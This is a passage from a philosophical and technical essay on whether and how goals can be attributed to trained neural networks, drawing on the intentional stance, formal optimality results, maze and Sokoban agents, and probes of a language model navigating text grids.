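Researchers could also study these networks without looking inside them, by asking which goals would predict their behaviour. Dennett calls this approach the intentional stance. In an essay in *Brainstorms*, he tells of a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful for prediction, because an opponent could expect to spend much of the game chasing that queen. But no part of the program stated or represented a rule to get the queen out. The early queen moves came from many parts working together.

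McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give a mathematical account of the stance. They describe a system only by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after any history of inputs and actions. An observer imagines an environment and an event in it that counts as success. If no other policy would make success more likely, the observer may treat the system as believing that it is in that environment and wanting that success. The environment needn't be the real one, so the observer can attribute false beliefs to the system.

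Suppose a simple machine reaches a fork in a maze. It can detect whether the cheese is on the left or the right, but it always turns right, which leads to a corner. The table gives the best turn for four combinations of goal and belief.

| Goal and belief that an observer might attribute | Best turn with cheese on the right | Best turn with cheese on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese; the cheese is where it appears to be | Right | Left |
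| Reach the right-hand corner | Right | Right |
| Reach the cheese; it is probably on the right, whatever the picture shows | Right | Right |
| Succeed at something that a single left turn would make impossible | Right | Right |

If the cheese is always on the right, as in the original training, the machine's behaviour is optimal for all four combinations of goal and belief. Moving the cheese to the left rules out only the combination in the top row. The machine could still be after cheese if it falsely believes the cheese is on the right. If it gives probability q to the cheese being on the right, turning right succeeds with probability q and turning left with probability 1 − q, so turning right is best whenever q is above one half.

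The bottom row illustrates a theorem. For any deterministic policy, McGregor and colleagues construct an environment in which every departure from that policy destroys all chance of success, so the policy is the only optimal one. Phosphofructokinase would therefore count as optimal for some goal if its response were exactly the same each time, and so would a stone. This means that being optimal for some goal doesn't distinguish systems that have goals from systems that don't. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and acknowledge that their framework can't yet identify which attributions are more natural or useful than others.

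One response is to limit the list of goals. Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a route through a small grid. One averages the probability of the route over possible goals, with one goal for each square, and the other averages it over possible policies, including ones with no goal. Under this comparison, a route to the place where the goal used to be was almost certainly goal-directed. A memorised series of moves that got stuck when the starting point changed had only a 7 per cent probability of being goal-directed. The method works because the list leaves out the goal "do exactly this or fail", so the result depends on which goals researchers include. Langosco and colleagues say a good list is hard to choose for realistic systems and the calculation soon becomes too large.

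In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived bounds on how well anyone could predict what an agent will do in new surroundings from its behaviour alone, even assuming that the agent acts on a model of the world.

### Looking for the goal inside

The alternative is to look for an internal state that carries the goal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post from an online forum, calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if researchers can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. The post points out that a maze-solver might behave the same whether it used a good set of rules of thumb or a systematic search. A commenter objected that the two would behave differently in some mazes, even if nobody had tried them yet. That is likely for any rules short enough to write down, which is why tests in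 unfamiliar conditions are useful. But a long enough list of rules could match the search in every maze of a given size, and researchers could then tell the two apart only by looking inside the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reject both methods as objective measures. They challenge the behavioural method with the example of a mouse in a maze without cheese. No path leads to cheese, so all paths are equally good and random wandering counts as optimal. A stone that "wants" cheese but can't move also counts as behaving optimally. They accept that technical changes can handle such cases. For example, one existing measure scores any system zero if it can't affect the outcome, and another estimates what a system can do before checking whether it uses that ability.

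They think the problem of granularity is harder. A mouse that runs to some cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, food in general, or cheese right now. One can always add another detail to the goal, and the behaviour so far will fit the goal with or without it. Two mice in one maze create another problem, because the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

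They argue against looking inside a system for its goal, because different systems can pursue the same goal by very different means and may share no common internal state. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. A mouse might search only for something yellow, and count as searching for cheese because cheese is the yellow thing in its surroundings. They cite evidence that brain cells in mice track progress through a task, which could guide a mouse without a separate representation of the goal. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used a classifier to try to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance.

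This last result is weaker than it looks, because units in different networks can do the same job in different positions, and a classifier that reads raw weights may miss what the networks have in common. Taufeeque and colleagues instead looked for channels that predicted future moves, and found similar ones in four more separately trained Sokoban networks. These networks all had the same design, so the finding doesn't rule out very different mechanisms in other systems. But it shows that researchers can sometimes find the same kind of plan in more than one network.

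Experiments can also answer some questions about how specifically to describe the network's goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze network to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But if nothing in the network differs between "cheese" and "cheese now", and no test separates them, there may be no fact about which it is after. Its goal could still be real, but it would be less specific than the words people use for it. The mouse that looks for yellow things resembles *E. coli*, which swims towards methyl-aspartate although it can't use the chemical as food. In both cases, researchers can find out what the system responds to and then decide separately whether to name the goal after that or after what it usually leads to.

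In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that behaviour alone is not enough, citing Rajcic and Søgaard among others, and so combine behavioural and representational evaluation. They studied OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a grid written as text. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. The model always fetched the key when a locked door blocked the way. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Someone judging from behaviour alone might credit the model with a separate goal of collecting keys.

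Probes recovered a rough map from the model's activations, with approximate positions for the model and its target, and the model's moves mostly fit this map. Researchers can therefore tell whether a wrong move follows from an error in the map or doesn't fit the map at all, which helps with the trade-off between goals and beliefs in the table. The probes don't solve the problem of granularity, because the researchers chose in advance what to probe for.

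Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the observer's model of it. That seems right for a score based on behaviour, because the score depends on the list of goals, but it seems too strong for the Sokoban network. Observers may disagree about whether to call its path channels a goal or a plan, but they will all get the same result if they change the activations and watch where the box goes. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such methods can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions, though they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of several interacting agents.

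### Fixed weights and cases nobody listed

The weights stop changing when training ends, so the maze network gives the same five probabilities whenever it receives the same picture. The Sokoban network has a memory, but its response is also fixed if we count the memory's contents as an input. Both networks therefore have a fully specified input–output relation that can be stored in a file.

Nobody could list the maze network's response to every possible picture, though. Each picture has 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. If each value can take 256 settings, the number of possible pictures has almost 30,000 digits. The network was trained on a tiny fraction of them, yet it found its way through new mazes. Bush and colleagues found that their Sokoban network also made plans in levels unlike any in its training, with extra boxes and targets or with walls that appeared and disappeared.

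Winning doesn't discuss trained networks, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from these experiments. A system can act appropriately in cases that nobody listed and still have closed-ended control. A satellite navigation system already does this to some extent, but it uses a rule its engineers wrote for finding a quick route, whereas nobody wrote the Sokoban network's rule for extending paths. So an animal's success in a new situation isn't evidence of open-ended control, even if nobody wrote the rule it follows.

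The network's failures fit a fixed rule better than an ability to select whatever is appropriate. The Sokoban network solves zigzag levels on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares but fails on larger ones. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its activations fade as a path gets longer, probably because it trained only on 10 by 10 grids. When they multiplied certain weights by 1.2, the network could sustain longer paths and solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25. A larger grid doesn't make the right route any less appropriate, so only the mechanism explains why the network stops finding it and why increasing the weights helps.

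The maze network's control is fully specified but not well understood. Mini and colleagues' three distances predicted its choice between cheese and corner only 82 per cent of the time. Researchers understand the Sokoban network much better, though they still can't say when it will leave one box half-way and move another, or why shifting the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. A printout of the maze network's 3.5 million weights would specify everything the network does without reference to what is best. That would satisfy Winning's ban on norms, but it wouldn't explain to a reader why the mouse walks past the cheese.
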